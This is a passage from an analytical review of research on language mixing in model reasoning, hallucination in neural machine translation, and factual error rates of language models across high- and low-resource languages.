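To test whether mixing languages helps, Li and colleagues blocked all English words while QwQ-32B-Preview solved the Chinese version of MATH500. Accuracy fell by 5.6 points from 90.6%, a drop unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0017). But on 118 fill-in-the-blank problems from China's university entrance exam, the same restriction raised accuracy. Li and colleagues think the model reasons better in Chinese on these problems but switches to English anyway.

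Blocking English could lower accuracy even if mixing languages did not help the model. Whenever the model's first choice is an English word, the block forces it to write something else and continue from text it would not otherwise have written. The block also removes words like "wait", which may prompt the model to check its work. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the restriction itself may reduce performance. A good control would block about as many of the model's first-choice Chinese words, forcing it to use other Chinese words. If accuracy fell just as much, the loss of English would not explain the drop.

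In DeepSeek's experiment with the language reward, the model had time to adapt to one language during training, and its mathematics scores held up. That experiment used a different model and different problems, but much of the 5.6-point loss may well have come from imposing the restriction suddenly.

### Predicting which switches help

Li and colleagues also trained a probe, a small neural network that predicts from the model's internal activations whether a switch would help. To get training examples, they had the model finish the same solution with and without a given switch. They labelled the switch helpful if only the version with it reached the right answer, and harmful if only the version without it did. The model made some of the switches itself, and the researchers forced others. Of the 2,670 switches they labelled on the exam problems, 76% made no difference, 14% helped and 10% did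 harm. Changing almost any word can alter the rest of a long solution, so the effects of some helpful and harmful switches probably had little to do with language.

When the probe decided which switches to block and which to force, accuracy rose by 2.92 points on the exam problems and 1.62 points on MATH500. The abstract gives only the larger figure, which is less reliable. Each test used about a fifth of the 118 exam problems, or roughly 24, so a 2.92-point gain is less than one extra correct answer per test. The researchers' score for the quality of the probe's decisions was also practically zero on these problems (0.00014, where 0 means no net benefit). The probe may detect something real on MATH500, but the evidence that it can tell good switches from bad ones is weak.

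### Evidence from more models and languages

In *x1*, Ye, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained models to choose a reasoning language for each question. They had a model reason about the same question in English and in another language, kept the version with the better answer, and trained the model on it. The resulting x1 models did slightly better than the originals. On MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems in ten languages, the largest model's score rose from 83.98 to 84.43.

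To study mixing separately, they looked at questions where x1 had not changed its main reasoning language. They calculated the net benefit, the share of questions that only x1 got right minus the share that only the original model got right. On MGSM it was 0.26% where x1 mixed more than the original and 0.21% where it mixed less, a difference of one question in 2,000. On harder competition problems the figures were 0.85% and 0.11%. These results show only an association, since the training may also have changed the reasoning in other ways, and x1 did better than the original even where it mixed less.

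Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Think Multilingual, Not Harder*, studied a much wider range of models and languages. Their CORE corpus contains 7,000 pieces of reasoning from 15 models, with prompts in 18 languages. After controlling for differences between models, the amount of text available in each language and the difficulty of the questions, they found no significant relationship between how often a model switched languages and whether its answer was right.

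They later analysed 80,532 answers from three models and 120 fine-tuned versions of them. Frequent switching was associated with slightly fewer correct answers, but a more even balance between languages was associated with more. Both could be true if long stretches in each language help and constant switching does not. For example, a model might quote the question in Hindi and then work through it in English. Lin and Jurgens found that models often switched languages to quote or translate the prompt.

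Answers were also correct more often when the mixed reasoning used accurate terms, and less often when it sounded natural. A language model rated both qualities, and its naturalness ratings correlated only moderately (0.45) with an existing set of ratings, so the finding about naturalness should be treated with some caution.

### Reasoning in a language with less training data

QwQ-32B-Preview is strong in Chinese, so making it reason only in Chinese is a fairly mild restriction. In *Pushing on Multilingual Reasoning Models with Language-Mixed Chain-of-Thought*, Son, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained two small models on Korean questions with reasoning in English, Korean or a deliberate mixture. The mixed reasoning was mostly English but left names, quotations and key terms in Korean, and the researchers kept only examples with between 5% and 20% Korean characters.

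| Language of reasoning | Mathematics, Gemma 3 4B | Mathematics, Kanana 1.5 8B | Korean language and culture, Gemma 3 4B | Korean language and culture, Kanana 1.5 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 48.1 | 60.5 | 50.3 | 66.2 |
| Korean | 25.6 | 31.8 | 40.6 | 67.2 |
| Mixed | 55.8 | 57.4 | 54.9 | 74.6 |

Reasoning only in Korean nearly halved the mathematics scores compared with reasoning in English. Mixed-language reasoning did best in three of these four comparisons, and on a third test, of general and professional knowledge, it beat English by less than a point. Son and colleagues ran each comparison only once. The mathematics scores are consistent with a test of 129 problems, in which case English's lead over mixed-language reasoning for Kanana would be only four problems.

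The experiments didn't block any words, so a sudden restriction can't explain these results. But another model, Qwen3-32B, wrote the reasoning used for training, and if its Korean reasoning was worse, the smaller models would have learned from worse examples. The comparison is also weak evidence about languages with far less text than Korean.

Lin and Jurgens' larger set of answers includes four low-resource languages (Amharic, Igbo, Swahili and Yoruba) alongside Hindi, Indonesian and Malay. Across all seven languages, the odds of a right answer were about 1.5 times as high when the reasoning was mostly in English as when it was mostly in the prompt's language. If half the answers were right with reasoning mostly in the prompt's language, about 61% would be right with reasoning mostly in English. Training the models to translate sentences into English, without any examples of reasoning, raised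 accuracy in the low-resource languages by 1.7 points. If reasoning is weaker in these languages, rewarding only right answers will push a model to reason in other languages, as Zhang and colleagues argue.

English isn't the best choice for every question, though. On 3% to 9% of the MGSM problems, depending on the language, Qwen3-4B, the smallest of Ye and colleagues' Qwen models, answered correctly when it reasoned in the other language but incorrectly when it reasoned in English. Some of the wrong answers would probably have changed on a second attempt in English. The stronger evidence comes from x1, which used the question's own language most often where the original models had done worst, such as in Bengali, Swahili and Thai. Its changes of reasoning language also corrected more answers than they made wrong.

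### Mixed reasoning and wrong-language answers

A model can reason in one language and answer in another. Before Ye and colleagues retrained it, Qwen3-4B answered Swahili mathematics questions in Swahili only 26.4% of the time, while the larger Qwen3-32B did so 64.0% of the time. After retraining, Qwen3-4B reasoned in the specified language for 99.6% of these questions but answered in Swahili for only 24.0%. This is a problem for a Swahili speaker who can't read the explanation, whatever language the model reasoned in. R1's developers similarly warn that when a question is in neither English nor Chinese, R1 may use English for both the reasoning and the answer.

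Mixed-language reasoning does no harm to someone who reads only the answer, as long as the answer is in the right language, but it can be a nuisance to a student who wants to follow the steps. Lin and Jurgens found that prompts in Arabic, Hindi and Thai often led to reasoning mainly in Chinese, which many people writing those prompts couldn't check. Mixing also makes the reasoning harder to review for mistakes or dangerous content, although a translation tool would help. DeepSeek's safety reward covered both R1's reasoning and its answer, while the helpfulness reward covered only the answer.

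Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* that answers have received more attention than the reasoning behind them. The rates Zhang and colleagues published for commercial models in 2025 measure stray characters in translations, not how often those models mix languages while reasoning. DeepSeek's language reward, by contrast, applies to the reasoning. A developer who mainly wants users to get answers in their own language could instead reward the language of the answer and let the model reason in any language.

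## Why do translation systems invent text for unfamiliar input?

An answer in the right language can still be false. Translation is a good place to study this because the output can be checked against the source text. If a system translates a German sentence about subtlety into an English sentence about kidneys, a bilingual reader can tell, without looking up any facts, that the system invented the content. Poor retrieval can't be the cause, since these systems don't search for documents.

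Most of the detailed research dates from 2019 to 2023 and concerns dedicated translation systems far smaller than today's language models. Its error rates are out of date, but its explanations are still useful because researchers could retrain these small systems many times and change their training data, which outsiders can't do with a commercial model.

### How a translation loses its source

A neural translation system is in effect a language model of the target language that also receives the source sentence, x. It learns to predict each word of the translation from x and from the words before it, but nothing in its design forces it to use x. If the system represents an unfamiliar sentence badly, its predictions may come to depend almost entirely on its own earlier words:

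p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) ≈ p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

When a neural translation system gets unfamiliar input, it can stop relying on the source and continue its own text, as an ordinary language model does. The output is then fluent but has little or nothing to do with the source. Older statistical systems built translations from stored phrase pairs and had to account for every part of the source sentence, so they had less room to invent.

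Müller, Rios and Sennrich (2019), in *Domain Robustness in Neural Machine Translation*, compared neural and statistical translation systems on unfamiliar subjects. They trained one of each on 1.1 million German–English sentence pairs from medical texts, then tested both on texts from medicine, law, computing, film and television subtitles, and the Koran. The neural system translated a German sentence meaning "But be subtle about it" as "Pharmacokinetic parameters are not significantly affected in patients with renal impairment".

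The difference between the systems didn't show up in automatic scores. The neural system's BLEU score fell from 61.5 on medical text to an average of 11.7 on other subjects, and the statistical system's fell from 58.4 to 11.8. One of the researchers therefore judged 100 sentence pairs per subject, with human translations mixed in, without knowing where each translation came from. The researcher judged fluency from the translation alone.

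On medical text, only 1% to 2% of translations from either the neural or the statistical system had nothing to do with the source. On the other subjects, 84% of the neural system's translations were inadequate, compared with 57% of the statistical system's. The neural system's errors were also more fluent. On the Koran, 36% of its translations read fluently, compared with only 2% of the statistical system's. Müller and colleagues counted a translation as a hallucination if it was inadequate but at least partly fluent. By that definition, 35% of the neural system's translations outside medicine were hallucinations, compared with 4% of the statistical system's.

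The 84% is therefore not a hallucination rate. If it covers the same sentences as the 35%, more than half of the neural system's inadequate translations weren't fluent either.

Unknown words explain only part of the drop. The training data lacked about 20% of the words in the computing test and about 19% of those in the Koran test, but the neural system scored 17.1 on computing and 1.1 on the Koran. Training on all five subjects raised its average score on the four non-medical ones from 11.7 to 35.4, so most of the test sentences were translatable. It still scored below 19 on both the Koran and the subtitles, which are probably harder to translate even with training on those subjects.

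Translation systems for smaller languages are especially prone to this problem because the translated text available in those languages often covers only a few subjects. Romansh, an official language of Switzerland, has about 40,000 native speakers. Müller and colleagues trained a German–Romansh system on 100,000 sentence pairs, mostly from legal text and press releases. It scored 52.5 on legal text but 18.9 on blog posts.

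### Four terms for two distinctions

Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt (2021), in *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, distinguish hallucinations by what triggers them. A hallucination under perturbation occurs when a small change to the source, such as a typing error or an extra word, turns a decent translation into an unrelated one. A natural hallucination occurs with unaltered text.

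They also divide natural hallucinations by what they look like. Detached output is fluent but unrelated to the source. One of their systems translated a German sentence about rigorous inspections into text that began "blood alone moves the wheel of history". Oscillatory output repeats itself. A sentence about a factory reaching 30 million pizzas became a string of clauses about what the US "has been" in the past two decades. Even readers who don't know the source language can usually spot oscillatory output easily, but detached output can pass for a real translation.

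### Rare examples and bad training pairs

Raunak and colleagues suspected that hallucinations under perturbation come from examples that a system has learned by heart. They trained ten systems, each on a random selection of about 101,000 sentence pairs out of 160,000 from German–English talks. For each pair i they calculated a memorisation value:

mem(i) = average score on i when it was in the training data − average score on i when it was not

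A high memorisation value means that the systems could translate the sentence only if they had been trained on that sentence and its translation. The researchers then added a common word to the start of each source sentence, trying 30 different words. At least one of these words produced a hallucination for 51 of the 100 most memorised sentences, compared with one of 100 others chosen at random.

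This looks like a real failure to generalise, because the system had the right translation but lost it when the input changed slightly. But the memorised sentences were also unusual in other ways, which may be why they were fragile. One was "gobble, gobble, gobble, gobble" and another was about adding even numbers. The result also depends on how one measures memorisation. Counting only exact matches with the reference translation shrank the difference to 8 sentences versus 4.

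For natural hallucinations, Raunak and colleagues blamed bad training data. They added 21,000 sentence pairs in which the two sentences had nothing to do with each other, about 12% of the total, in four different patterns. They then tested each system on the same 21 German sentences:

| Bad pairs added | Output for the 21 test sentences |
|---|---|
| Different sources, each with a different target | 7 hallucinations |
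| Different sources, sharing 21 targets | 9 hallucinations, 8 of them exact copies of a training sentence |
| 21 sources, each with 1,000 different targets | 16 repetitive translations |
| 21 pairs, each repeated 1,000 times | The wrong translation from the training data every time |
| None | No hallucinations |

From English to German, the first three patterns led to only 3, 2 and 10 such outputs, so the exact numbers mean little. Repetitive output was linked to sources with many conflicting targets in both translation directions.

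In the last two patterns, the training data contained the test sentences with wrong translations, so the systems were doing roughly what they were trained to do. The second pattern is more revealing because the system had never seen the test sentences. But it had seen thousands of others from the same outside collection paired with a few stock sentences, and it apparently learned to answer that kind of German with one of them. That behaviour is closer to overgeneralising from bad examples than to failing to generalise.

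The bad data hardly affected ordinary test scores, which stayed between 33.3 and 34.0 BLEU, compared with 33.7 for the clean system. A developer who looked only at the average score would have missed the problem.

Such errors can also spread through distillation, in which developers train a new system, the student, on translations by an existing one, the teacher. Using an automatic check, Raunak and colleagues found 41 likely hallucinations in the original training pairs, 120 in a clean teacher's translations of them, and 688 in translations by the teacher trained on the second pattern. *Multi-Hypothesis Distillation of Multilingual Neural Translation Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) reports potentially fewer hallucinations in low-resource languages when students learn from randomly sampled translations instead of the teacher's most likely ones.

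### Errors that lead to more errors

A translation system learns from correct text, but in use it has to continue from its own output, including any mistakes. This mismatch, called exposure bias, could explain how one wrong word leads to an invented sentence. It may also contribute to off-target translation, where the output is in the wrong language.

Wang and Sennrich (2020), in *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, tested German–English systems trained on medical data with unfamiliar kinds of text. One source sentence, from the Koran, is an instruction not to listen to those who deny the truth. The system translated it as "Do not drive or use machines". "Do not" is a reasonable start, since the German sentence contains "nicht" ("not"), but the rest is a continuation that would be familiar from medical text.

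The researchers trained the systems further with a method that uses the system's own translations. Minimum risk training samples several candidate translations ỹ of a sentence, compares each with the reference y and minimises the expected loss:

risk = Σ P(ỹ | x) · Δ(ỹ, y)

Here P(ỹ | x) is the candidate's probability, scaled so that the candidates' probabilities add up to 1, and Δ is 1 minus the candidate's BLEU score, which ranges from 0 to 1. A fluent but unrelated candidate has a loss close to 1, so training makes it less likely. On unfamiliar subjects, the hallucination rate fell from 35% to 29% in one version of the system and from 33% to 26% in another. Annotators judged 500 translations from each system, and the reductions were statistically significant.

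Wang and Sennrich also compared the probabilities that the original system assigned to correct translations and to random medical sentences of the same length. The correct translation was clearly more probable only for the first few words. After that, the probabilities were about the same, so there was little to steer the system away from a wrong start.

This would also explain why searching more widely for a probable translation led to more hallucinations. Suppose the first word of a stock medical sentence is 20 times less likely than the first word of the correct translation, but each later word has a probability of 0.4, compared with 0.3 in the correct translation. The medical sentence becomes more probable after 11 more words. A wide search may keep it long enough to select it, whereas a narrow search drops it at the start. In the better of the two original systems, hallucinations rose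 from 27% when the search kept one unfinished translation to 39% when it kept 50. The narrowest search didn't choose words at random, so unlucky sampling can't explain the 27%.

Exposure bias is at most part of the explanation, as Wang and Sennrich acknowledge, because roughly four-fifths of the hallucinations remained after the extra training. That training also rewarded whole translations for matching the reference, which might have reduced hallucinations for reasons unrelated to exposure bias. *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery* (2019) describes the link to hallucination as potential and argues that some earlier attempts to measure exposure bias measured something else.

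A later experiment adds some support for the idea. In *Progressive Translation*, Wang, Liu and Lam (2023) trained systems to write a word-for-word version, a reordered version and then the finished translation. When the three always came in that order, the average score on unfamiliar subjects fell from 13.9 to 7.9, perhaps because the final translation relied on faulty drafts. Training on all possible orders raised it to 16.6. Their full method also reduced hallucinations.

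### Looking inside the system

These experiments changed how the systems were trained and looked at their output. Other researchers examined the systems' internal calculations and reached different conclusions about where information from the source text is lost.

Yan, Meng and Zhou (2022), in *Probing Causes of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translations*, attribute hallucinations mainly to the first step, in which the encoder converts each source word into a list of numbers called an embedding. They trained an English–German system on news and tested it on 7,883 sentences from talks, and a program labelled 652 of the translations as hallucinations. They then froze the system and trained a probe to predict the words of the correct translation from each layer's numbers.

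From the embeddings alone, the probe correctly predicted 39.0% of the words across all the sentences, but only 28.6% in the hallucinated ones. After six more layers, the figures were 43.4% and 31.5%, so most of the gap was already present in the embeddings. This suggests that the system had never learned some of the words well, which is a form of missing knowledge.

The probe used cross-attention, the part of the decoder that selects which source words matter for the next translated word. Without it, the gap between ordinary and hallucinated sentences, measured with a different score, grew from 7.3 to 17.5 points across the layers. Yan and colleagues conclude that cross-attention makes up for some of the encoder's errors. They also call it the decoder component most affected by hallucination, because the gap nearly vanished when they removed it from a decoder layer. But in the last layer,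 removing it cut accuracy across all sentences from 68.0% to 5.4%, which left little room for a gap.

The method for choosing hallucinations has a more basic problem. The program selected translations that shared almost no words with the reference. Sentences with many poorly learned words would be more likely to meet that condition, whether the system invented fluent text or just translated badly.

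Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection*, traced how much each word contributed to the output. Their method divides the credit for every new word between the source words xᵢ and the words yⱼ already written, so that

Σ R(xᵢ) + Σ R(yⱼ) = 1

The researchers misspelled words, changed capital letters or added a word in English sentences, and compared the Chinese translations before and after. In one case, a few spelling mistakes caused the system to translate a sentence about American Republicans abroad as one about moderators' right to delete comments. The source's share of the credit was slightly higher in such hallucinations than in good translations, by about 0.1, whereas it should be lower if a hallucinating system ignores its source.

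When the system hallucinated, most of the source's contribution came from a few words, especially near the beginning of the sentence, and these words stayed the same at every step. In good translations, the contribution moved through the source sentence as the translation progressed. A small classifier trained on these patterns also recognised natural hallucinations, so the patterns aren't limited to sentences with typing errors.

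This conflicts with the idea that a hallucinating system relies on its own output and neglects the source. Both may still be true if the system uses the source but gets little information from it. For example, a system that attends to the same three words at every step could be strongly influenced by the source and still miss the rest of the sentence.

These findings are harder to reconcile with those of Yan and colleagues, who trace the problem to weak word embeddings. There may be two kinds of hallucination. Xu and colleagues found that their classifier could miss cases in which the system mistranslated a long stretch of rare or unknown words, because the contributions then looked normal. Those cases fit Yan and colleagues' account. In the cases triggered by typing errors, the system had already translated nearly the same sentence well, so weak embeddings are a poor explanation.

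### A hundred languages in one system

Guerreiro, Alves and colleagues (2023), in *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models*, moved from small systems with one language pair to M2M-100, a family of open models that translate between 100 languages. Its training data contained about 7.5 billion sentence pairs from the web. The researchers also tested SMaLL100, a smaller model distilled from the largest M2M-100 model. They translated Wikipedia text between English and 32 other languages, in both directions:

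| Model | Parameters | Low-resource, average (%) | Low-resource, median (%) | Medium-resource, average (%) | High-resource, average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMaLL100 | 330 million | 2.35 | 0.57 | 0.055 | 0.005 |
| M2M-100, small | 418 million | 15.20 | 2.86 | 0.254 | 0.025 |
| M2M-100, medium | 1.2 billion | 12.53 | 1.42 | 0.110 | 0.010 |
| M2M-100, large | 12 billion | 11.22 | 2.19 | 0.034 | 0.000 |

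The average hallucination rates for low-resource languages are much higher than the medians because a few translation directions did extremely badly. Models also hallucinated more when translating from English than into it. For the small M2M-100 model, the rates were 6.2% and 1.8%. The medium model hallucinated nearly half the time on language pairs with little or no direct training data, such as Afrikaans and Zulu.

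Hallucinations in low-resource languages were also more often detached than repetitive. The reported rates may be too low, because detached hallucinations were identified by an unusually small contribution from the source. This method would miss any hallucination with a large source contribution, which Xu and colleagues say is possible.

Making the model almost 30 times larger cut the low-resource hallucination rate by only about a quarter, while SMaLL100, the smallest model, did far better. Its training gave every language pair equal weight, and its decoder has three layers instead of twelve. Guerreiro and colleagues suggest that a weaker decoder has to rely more on the encoder. This fits the idea that models hallucinate when they are good at producing language but only weakly guided by the source text. But SMaLL100 differs from the other models in several ways, so we can't tell which of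 them helped. Fewer hallucinations also didn't always mean better translations.

More than one in eight hallucinations in Tamil contained toxic language, and the same passages appeared for different source sentences and in different models. The researchers found exact matches in the web text used to create the training data, as the experiment with thousands of sources and a few stock targets would predict. SMaLL100 had inherited some of these passages from its teacher.

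Medical text, however, did not generally make the models hallucinate more. In low-resource languages, the small model hallucinated in 7.8% of Wikipedia translations and 6.3% of translations about COVID-19. Guerreiro and colleagues think the huge training set covered so many subjects that medicine was no longer unfamiliar. If so, broader training data can largely remove the effect that Müller and colleagues found, at least for subjects common on the web.

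The researchers also tested the March 2023 version of ChatGPT, but only for hallucinations under perturbation. The rate was 0.06% in low-resource languages, 0.18% in medium-resource ones and zero in high-resource ones. Many of these failures were off-target translations, added text or refusals, including a claim that an English sentence couldn't be translated into Vietnamese. Some count as language confusion or plain failure rather than hallucination. Most of the failures went away when the researchers asked again, so chance seems to have played a large part here. They couldn't check ChatGPT for natural detached hallucinations because their method requires access to a model's internal calculations.

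If a hallucination can be detected, one possible remedy is to have a second system translate the sentence. Other M2M-100 models often repaired repetitive output but were less successful with detached hallucinations, presumably because they were trained on the same bad data. ChatGPT and NLLB, a translation model from a different family, improved the translations much more and almost eliminated repetition. NLLB generally did better than ChatGPT on low- and medium-resource languages.

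### Current language models and small languages

Measurements of hallucination in recent language models are scattered and use different definitions. *Synthetic Fluency* (2025), a study of translation into Irish that also covers made-up Irish words, notes that few researchers have examined hallucination in translations by large language models. An invented word in an otherwise sensible sentence is neither detached nor repetitive, so the older categories of hallucination don't cover it well.

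*Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization* (2025) still reports a substantial number of repetitive hallucinations, an older pattern. Of the 2,178 source sentences that led to hallucinations when translated from English to Chinese, only 5 to 19 did so in each of the other target languages. Difficult source sentences therefore can't be the main cause, and either the target language or chance plays a part.

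*LLMs for Low-Resource Dialect Translation Using Context-Aware Prompting* (2025) tested five models on translation between Bangla and Sylheti, a related low-resource language variety. Human annotators checked 200 sentences in each direction and typically found problems in 15% to 17% of translations with ordinary prompts. Adding guidance about Sylheti to the prompt lowered this to between 12.6% and 13.8%. The improvement is small for a sample of this size, though it appeared in all five models. The annotators also counted translations that were merely inconsistent in meaning, so these rates are not comparable with those for M2M-100.

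*Is Machine Translation Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (Bansal, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) covers the most recent models. It tested GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5 and others on pandemic information in 36 languages. All of them translated high-resource languages well, but some scored below 5 BLEU when translating from English into certain low-resource languages, such as Dinka. The researchers take such scores from language models as a sign of hallucination, but a low score can also come from clumsy translation, and they give no overall hallucination rate. The Gemini and Claude models were among their makers' smaller ones, so larger models may do better.

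Bansal and colleagues report that only GPT-5.4-mini fully supported all 36 languages in both directions. They judged support by how often a model returned nothing, refused, repeated itself or used the wrong language, so a fluent Dinka sentence with invented content would pass. Claude Haiku 4.5 failed this test in Dinka, but an aid worker who can't read Dinka would at least notice a blank answer or a refusal.

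## Do models state more falsehoods in languages with less training data?

Studies disagree on whether chat models state more falsehoods when they answer factual questions in languages with less training data. Chat models could well do so, because a model trained on little Icelandic text has had fewer examples from which to learn facts in Icelandic and how to state them. Guerreiro and colleagues found a similar pattern in translation, where the M2M-100 models they tested invented text far more often in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones.

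Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?*, collected long answers in 30 languages from 11 small open models in six families. They estimated the share of hallucinated tokens in each language and found no correlation with the amount of text in Common Crawl or the number of Wikipedia articles in that language. The rate was lowest in Sindhi (5.83%), even though its Wikipedia has only about 18,000 articles, and highest in Hebrew (16.81%).

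*Multilingual hallucination gaps* (Chataigner, Taïk and Farnadi, 2024) and *A multilingual hallucination benchmark* (Thoresen and Smart, 2026) both found more hallucination in lower-resource languages.

### Biographies in 19 languages

Chataigner and colleagues picked 485 well-known people who have Wikipedia pages in all 19 languages and asked six open models for a biography of each person in every language. They scored the answers with FActScore, a method that other researchers had developed for English. A language model splits each biography into short, single-fact statements, such as a date of birth, then judges whether each one is true by comparing it with a relevant Wikipedia passage. The score is the share of statements that Wikipedia supports, with a penalty for answers that contain fewer than ten statements.

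The researchers wrote the prompts in English or in the language they wanted answers in, and compared the answers with the English Wikipedia or with the edition in that language. For comparisons with the English edition, GPT-4 first translated the answers into English. The table gives average scores in percent, except in the last column, which gives the average number of statements per answer for English prompts.

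| Language of the biography | English prompt, English Wikipedia | Own-language prompt, English Wikipedia | Own-language prompt, own-language Wikipedia | Statements per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 73.7 | 71.8 | 70.3 | 79 |
| High-resource, such as Spanish | 70.2 | 69.3 | 58.5 | 68 |
| Medium-resource, such as Hindi | 64.7 | 61.3 | 47.8 | 54 |
| Low-resource, such as Swahili | 56.9 | 47.6 | 44.4 | 38 |

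The scores fall at every step in all three set-ups. The researchers removed answers in the wrong language before scoring the rest, so language confusion doesn't explain the decline. Few answers remained in Malay and Javanese, because the models rarely wrote in either language.

### Questions about a supplied article

A model writing a biography has to recall facts. Thoresen and Smart removed this requirement by giving five open models a Wikipedia article with each question, whose answer appears word for word in the article. They used 1,000 test questions per language. To find tokens that the article didn't support, they trained a small classifier on correct answers and on versions with errors inserted by GPT-5-mini. The table shows the results in percent. Four of the models have 12 to 70 billion parameters, and Qwen3-0.6B has 0.6 billion.

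| Language | Qwen3-0.6B, tokens flagged | Qwen3-0.6B, answers with a flagged token | Four larger models, tokens flagged | Four larger models, answers with a flagged token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 3 | 7 | 1–2 | 1–3 |
| German | 9 | 17 | 3–5 | 4–6 |
| Danish | 17 | 52 | 7–8 | 8–13 |
| Icelandic | 36 | 60 | 15–20 | 18–27 |

Even the model with the fewest flagged Icelandic answers had 18% of them flagged, compared with 1% of its English answers. If these figures are right, missing facts can't fully explain falsehoods in smaller languages, because the articles given to the models contained the correct answers. The models may have misread the Icelandic articles or had trouble writing the answers.

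### Correcting an unreliable detector

Obaid ul Islam and colleagues also used a classifier, but they corrected its count for its known error rates. In each language they measured its precision P, the share of flagged tokens that really are hallucinated, and its recall R, the share of hallucinated tokens that it flags. If it flags H tokens out of N, the estimated hallucination rate is

rate = (P × H) / (R × N)

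Suppose the classifier flags 100 of 1,000 tokens, with a precision of 0.6 and a recall of 0.75. Then 60 of the flagged tokens are hallucinated. Those 60 are three-quarters of all the hallucinated tokens, so there are 80 in total, and the hallucination rate is 8%.

The accuracy of the estimate depends on the accuracy of the values for precision and recall. For most languages, these values came from passages that GPT-4 had written and then filled with labelled errors. In five languages, the researchers also paid people to mark the errors in the same passages. The table compares the classifier's F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) on the two sets of labels. It also gives P/R, the ratio of precision to recall, which the formula multiplies by the share of flagged tokens.

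| Language | F1, GPT-4's labels | F1, human labels | P/R, GPT-4's labels | P/R, human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 89.5 | 65.0 | 1.04 | 0.79 |
| Russian | 89.1 | 65.5 | 1.08 | 0.92 |
| Turkish | 86.4 | 72.5 | 1.07 | 1.19 |
| Arabic | 82.5 | 61.6 | 1.25 | 1.39 |
| Chinese | 69.7 | 58.7 | 1.21 | 1.31 |

The average F1 score fell from 83.4 on GPT-4's labels to 64.7 on human labels. Even the lower figure may be too high, because the researchers hired only annotators whose labels agreed with GPT-4's at least 40% of the time in a trial.

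Obaid ul Islam and colleagues argue that the drop matters little because the estimate depends on the ratio of precision to recall, not on how high they are. But the ratio changes too, and for German, GPT-4's labels produce an estimate about a third higher than the human labels do. Across five languages and three models, the two sets of estimates correlated at 0.83, which the researchers take as evidence that synthetic labels are good enough. Much of that correlation arises because both estimates for a given language and model start from the same number of flagged tokens and differ only in the ratio. They would tend to rise and fall together even if the ratios were inaccurate.

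The correction also assumes that the classifier is as precise on ordinary answers as on the test passages, but precision depends on how many errors a text contains. The test passages were three to five sentences long, and GPT-4 put between four and five errors into each on average. Suppose 300 of every 1,000 tokens in such passages are hallucinated, and the classifier flags 225 of them along with 150 of the 700 correct ones. Its precision is 0.6 and its recall is 0.75, as before. In ordinary answers with 80 hallucinated tokens per 1,000, the same classifier would flag 60 of those and about 197 of the 920 correct ones. Applying the formula to these 257 flags would give a rate of about 21%, although the true rate is 8%. We don't know how large this distortion was in practice, or whether it was similar across languages.

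The correction greatly increases the Hebrew estimate. The classifier's recall in Hebrew was only 33%, so the formula multiplies the share of flagged tokens by about 2.5, compared with 1.2 for Sindhi. The published rates imply that the classifier flagged roughly 6.7% of the Hebrew tokens and 4.9% of the Sindhi ones. Most of the gap between these two languages, which have the highest and lowest rates in the study, therefore comes from the correction. Hebrew may have that many undetected hallucinations, but the evidence for them is a recall figure from synthetic text.

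### What could explain the disagreement

One possible explanation is that the researchers counted different things. A long answer has more chances to contain at least one error, so a language with longer answers can look worse when researchers count faulty answers instead of faulty tokens. But Icelandic had the highest rate by both measures in Thoresen and Smart's study. They point out that tokenizers split words in low-resource languages into more pieces. This gives the classifier more chances to flag something in each answer, but it wouldn't by itself raise the share of flagged tokens, because the total number of tokens also grows.

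Because models write longer answers in high-resource languages, they can state more falsehoods per answer in those languages without a larger share of the answer being false. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues found this pattern when they counted hallucinated tokens. The biographies show something similar. With English prompts, the average English biography contained 79 statements, of which about 21 (27%) were unsupported. In low-resource languages, the average was 38 statements, of which about 16 (42%) were unsupported.

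This doesn't reconcile the findings about rates, since one study found no trend in the share and the other found a clear one. FActScore's penalty for short answers may explain a little of the difference, but it is unlikely to explain much, because even the biographies in low-resource languages averaged well over ten statements.

Whether models answered from memory or from a supplied text doesn't explain the conflicting results either. Obaid ul Islam et al. and Chataigner et al. both tested models' memory and reached different conclusions, while Thoresen and Smart used a supplied text and found the same pattern as in the biographies.

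The detectors are a more plausible source of the disagreement. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues trained their detector on about 30,000 English examples machine-translated into the other languages. Translation errors could make it unreliable in ways that vary by language. Such noise would tend to make any real correlation between hallucination and the amount of available text look weaker, so their failure to find one is not strong evidence that none exists.

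Thoresen and Smart's classifier could have the opposite effect, because some of the errors it counted in Icelandic may be false alarms. Thoresen and Smart warn that it may raise more false alarms in lower-resource languages, and they did not correct its count. It labelled about 90% of tokens correctly in Danish and German tests, but those tests don't measure its accuracy in Icelandic.

All three studies also rely on Wikipedia, which covers much less in some languages than in others. A true statement can count as unsupported because, for example, the Swahili article doesn't mention it. Chataigner and colleagues checked how much this matters by scoring Wikipedia against itself. English pages scored between 90% and 100% against the same English pages, so the method makes some mistakes even when the two texts are identical. Pages from other editions scored much lower against the English ones.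 Chinese and Japanese biographies also scored much worse than those in other high-resource languages, but only when the researchers compared them with the Chinese and Japanese editions.

The choice of reference therefore affects the size of the gap but doesn't create it. When every biography was compared with the English Wikipedia, the score still fell from 73.7% in English to 56.9% in low-resource languages. GPT-4's mistakes in translating the biographies could account for some of this difference.

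The choice of languages and questions probably matters most. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues left out Amharic, Aymara, Hausa and Tamil because GPT-4 wrote too poorly in them to produce test passages. If hallucination rises mainly in the languages that models handle worst, excluding them would hide the rise. Chataigner and colleagues included Tamil, Swahili and Javanese.

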